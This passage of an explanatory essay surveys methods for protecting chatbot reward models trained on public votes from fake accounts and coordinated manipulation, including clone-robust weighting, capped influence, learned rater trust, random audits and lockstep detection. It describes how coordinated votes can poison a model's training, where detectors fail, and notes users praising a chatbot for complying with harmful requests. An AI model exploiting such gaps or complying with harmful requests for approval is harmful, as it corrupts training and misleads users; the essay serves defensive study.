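Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. In the example, this would cancel the effect of the extra votes, but it would count 20 Hungarian comparisons as heavily as 1,000 others. Fixing each group's weight at its usual share of traffic would be fairer if the operator knew that share from a period without manipulation. Someone also has to choose the groups. When Fleisig and colleagues selected prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content instead of language,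 models still rose by up to 14 places.

Developers who train on public votes have the same problem. The choice of prompts determines which situations the reward model learns about, even if every vote is sincere.

### Near-copies and capped votes

Some voting rules limit the effect of repetition. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that standard reward-model training lacks this property, because it ranks responses by their average win rate against all others.

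Suppose people prefer response B to A 60% of the time, A to Z 80% of the time, and B to Z 65% of the time. B's average win rate is 62.5% and A's is 60%, so B ranks first. Adding a near-copy of Z raises A's average to 66.7% and B's to 63.3%, so A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues reduce the weight of responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a list of numbers, with similar responses close together, and weight it by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. On a line from 0 to 1, for example, responses at 0.2 and 0.8 each get a weight of 0.5. Adding a near-copy at 0.82 leaves the first weight at 0.5 and splits the second into 0.31 and 0.19. More copies would divide the same half further.

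The method guarantees that adding a close enough copy of a response changes the reward of every response by an arbitrarily small amount. This guarantee assumes that each person values similar responses similarly, that people have compared every pair, and that the votes on each pair match the preferences of the whole population. Fake accounts violate the last assumption, so the method limits the damage from many near-identical responses but not from many fake accounts. If only an attacker's accounts have voted on a certain kind of response, they still determine its reward.

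In a small experiment with descriptions of Paris, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art under standard training. Under the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed. The experiment used a language model to simulate human raters, and Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often such copies cause problems in practice.

Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has to deal with duplicate accounts. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) describes Mehestan, a method for combining scores from people who have each judged only a few items. It first adjusts for differences in how people use the scale, then combines their scores with a modified median that starts at zero and shifts only as far as the votes move it.

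Mehestan has two guarantees. The first, resilience, is that any group of voters can change an item's score by at most L times the group's total voting weight, where the operator chooses L. With L = 0.01 and a weight of 1 per account, 30 coordinated accounts can move a score by at most 0.3 points, however extreme their ratings. The second guarantee covers honest voters. If they all have the same underlying preferences, and enough of them have judged items in common, the method recovers those preferences despite gaps in the data.

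The resilience guarantee holds for any item, even one that hardly anyone else has judged. Neither Yan and Van Roy's average bound nor trimmed matrix factorisation offers this. But the limit is per unit of voting weight, so ten times as many accounts can do ten times as much damage unless something else restricts their weight. The limit also applies to honest people, so if eight of them discover an excellent video, they can raise its score by only 0.08 points.

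*Solidago* (2022) describes the larger system that Tournesol has used since September 2023. The system assigns trust to users, partly through vouching by other users, before it gives them voting weight. More than 10,000 active users had supplied over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 per user. The system works at that scale, but its published robustness tests rely on simulated users. To apply it to a chatbot, an operator would again have to treat groups of responses as items.

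### Learning whom to trust

Training can also estimate how reliable each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives every rater a trust value t, which multiplies the difference in scores in the usual formula:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t × (score of A − score of B)))

If A's score is two points higher, a rater with trust value t = 1 should choose A 88% of the time, one with t = 0 chooses at random, and one with t = −1 chooses A 12% of the time. Training adjusts the scores and trust values together. A rater who consistently votes against the current scores gets a negative trust value, and each of that rater's votes then counts as evidence for the option they rejected.

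This uses hostile votes that other methods would discard, but it is risky. The formula gives the same probabilities if every score and every trust value changes sign, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a group is lying or everyone else is. If training starts by trusting everyone, the larger side will probably win, and a sincere minority's votes could count in favour of what it opposes.

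Older methods for learning from corrupted feedback have guarantees, but these typically assume that most of the data are clean, and the possible loss grows with the total amount of corruption. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) argues that this assumption is wrong for raters who are honest on most subjects and dishonest on a few. Such raters may be a small minority overall but a majority on the subject that matters to them.

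No way of combining votes can then recover the truth. Imagine that an attacker controls 60 of 100 accounts, and that 60 votes favour response B and 40 favour A. The 40 honest people may all have voted for A. Or they may all have voted for B, with the attacker dividing his 60 votes between the two. The totals are the same in both cases. (The construction in Ghasemi and Crowley's own proof would produce different votes in its two cases, but this one leads to the same conclusion.)

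The way out is to check some responses independently. Ghasemi and Crowley's method audits a random share p of responses and learns from the audits on which subjects each rater is reliable. It then gives each vote a weight to match. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that the total loss over T responses grows no faster than

√(T × v ÷ p) + k × √T + ε × T

Here v measures how complicated the pattern of dishonesty is, k is the number of features that describe a subject, and ε is the bias that the method tolerates. The first two terms shrink towards zero when averaged over many responses, and auditing four times as often halves the first. The last term doesn't shrink, so a small enough bias can persist forever.

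The proof assumes that the features can express both the quality of responses and the pattern of dishonesty, and that an audit identifies reliable raters better than chance. In simulations, the method recovered the truth when 80% of raters were hostile. Taking the median of the ratings, a standard precaution against extreme values, did worse than a method with no protection.

Random audits can be slow to reach the subject under attack. If experts check 1% of responses, and 1% of responses concern that subject, they will check an average of one response about it for every 10,000 responses overall.

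### Lockstep detection and influence limits for chatbot votes

There seem to be no published tests of lockstep detection or influence limits on votes about a chatbot's responses, so what follows is inferred from how those methods work elsewhere.

To apply SynchroTrap to chatbot votes, a developer could match accounts that voted the same way on similar prompts at about the same times, or that shared a source such as an IP address or a payment card. FRAUDAR's lower weight for popular items would help too, because accounts that vote on the same obscure subject are more suspicious than accounts that vote on the same common one. Neither method could do much to detect 200 accounts that each voted once, unless they shared a source.

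The closest evidence comes from a registry of AI agents on public blockchains, where people can rate the agents they have used. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. It flagged about nine in ten reviewers on the Base blockchain, nearly three-quarters of those on Ethereum and about three in five on BSC. Without their ratings, many agents had no valid ratings left. However, a shared source of money doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, since an employer might also fund several people's accounts.

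Innocent lockstep would also occur among chatbot users. When a class of 30 students gets the same assignment, they may ask nearly the same question, in the same hour, from the same university network. If the chatbot answers wrongly, many of them will give the answer a thumbs-down. By most measures, they would look more coordinated than a careful attacker.

Influence limits need later feedback that the attacker doesn't control, and expert audits could supply it:

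1. The developer picks some rated responses and has experts judge them without seeing the votes.
2. A model predicts each verdict with and without a given account's vote.
3. The account gains credit if its vote improved the prediction and loses credit if it made the prediction worse.
4. The developer limits the account's influence on training according to its credit.

Most people vote too rarely to gain influence quickly. In the earlier influence limiter example, a new account needed about 80 correct ratings to reach full influence. If experts audit 1% of rated responses, the account has to cast about 8,000 votes first. At ten votes a day, that takes more than two years. DSybil's doubling rule would need fewer audits per account, but accounts would still have to wait for them.

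A developer might shorten the wait by keeping one credit score for each group of linked accounts and using lockstep detection to choose which responses to audit. One LLM Hypnosis test had 100 malicious votes among 10,100. A random 1% audit would check 101 votes, about one of them malicious. If a detector had linked most of the malicious accounts, the same 101 audits could cover nearly all their votes. The experts would then decide whether the group was misleading the model, so the detector's false alarms would take up audit time but wouldn't silence anyone.

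With a single credit score, an account can earn trust on programming questions and then use it to promote a sleep supplement. Resnick and Sami accepted this gap. Ghasemi and Crowley's separate trust score for each subject is meant to close it, but requires audits on every subject where someone might cheat.

### Honest raters who look coordinated

Ghasemi and Crowley also show that trusting a dishonest rater does lasting damage, while distrusting an honest one only slows learning. This result would justify aggressive filtering if, as they assume, all honest raters report the same truth. But if honest people disagree, removing some of them changes what the model learns.

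The response to a flagged group can matter a great deal. Suppose forty casual users give a thumbs-up to an answer about a medicine, and twenty members of a patients' association, who know that the stated dose is wrong, all give it a thumbs-down on the same evening.

| Treatment of the 20 linked votes | Approval of the answer |
|---|---|
| Count them in full | 67% |
| Count them as five votes | 89% |
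| Remove them | 100% |
| Reverse them, as negative trust would | 100% |

Removing the group hides the error completely. Counting it as five votes leaves some sign of the error, and would also cut a dishonest group's influence by three-quarters.

Discarding raters from existing datasets can change the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. For 18.6% of prompts, this changed the majority's view of whether something was harmful, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They see this as a reason to worry about inconsistent answers, which may not express real preferences. But it also means that whoever sets the filter has considerable power over what counts as harmful.

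Bad votes are hard to tell from unusual ones, even when they come from a single rater. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, distinguish careless and malicious votes from "arbitrary" ones, which reflect the rater's own taste on an open-ended question. Arbitrary votes are honest, but they can disagree with the majority as often as the other two kinds.

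A language model may be a poor judge of which feedback is right, because users can notice problems that it misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty responses with and without users' comments on them. On 1,000 real cases, the comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

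They then selected the cases in which only the revision based on the user's comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the correct one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. A filter that relied on this judge would often reject feedback when the user knew something the models didn't. Ju and colleagues' cross-checks have a similar weakness, since they also treat disagreement with a model as a sign of bad data.

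These figures are less certain than they look because a model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on the real cases it agreed only weakly with human checkers (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on cases where the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. On those cases, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one, so it still missed many real corrections.

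Not all user feedback is worth protecting, either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise could be misleading. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users praised it for complying.

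Both studies used written comments, which give a developer more to check than a thumbs-down does. If the patients' association explains that the dose is wrong, a pharmacist can confirm it in minutes, and whether the members organised their votes no longer matters. Experts are less help when the complaint is about taste. If speakers of a regional dialect jointly object to how a chatbot imitates them, a panel that doesn't speak the dialect may see nothing wrong and discount the ratings of the only people able to judge the imitation.
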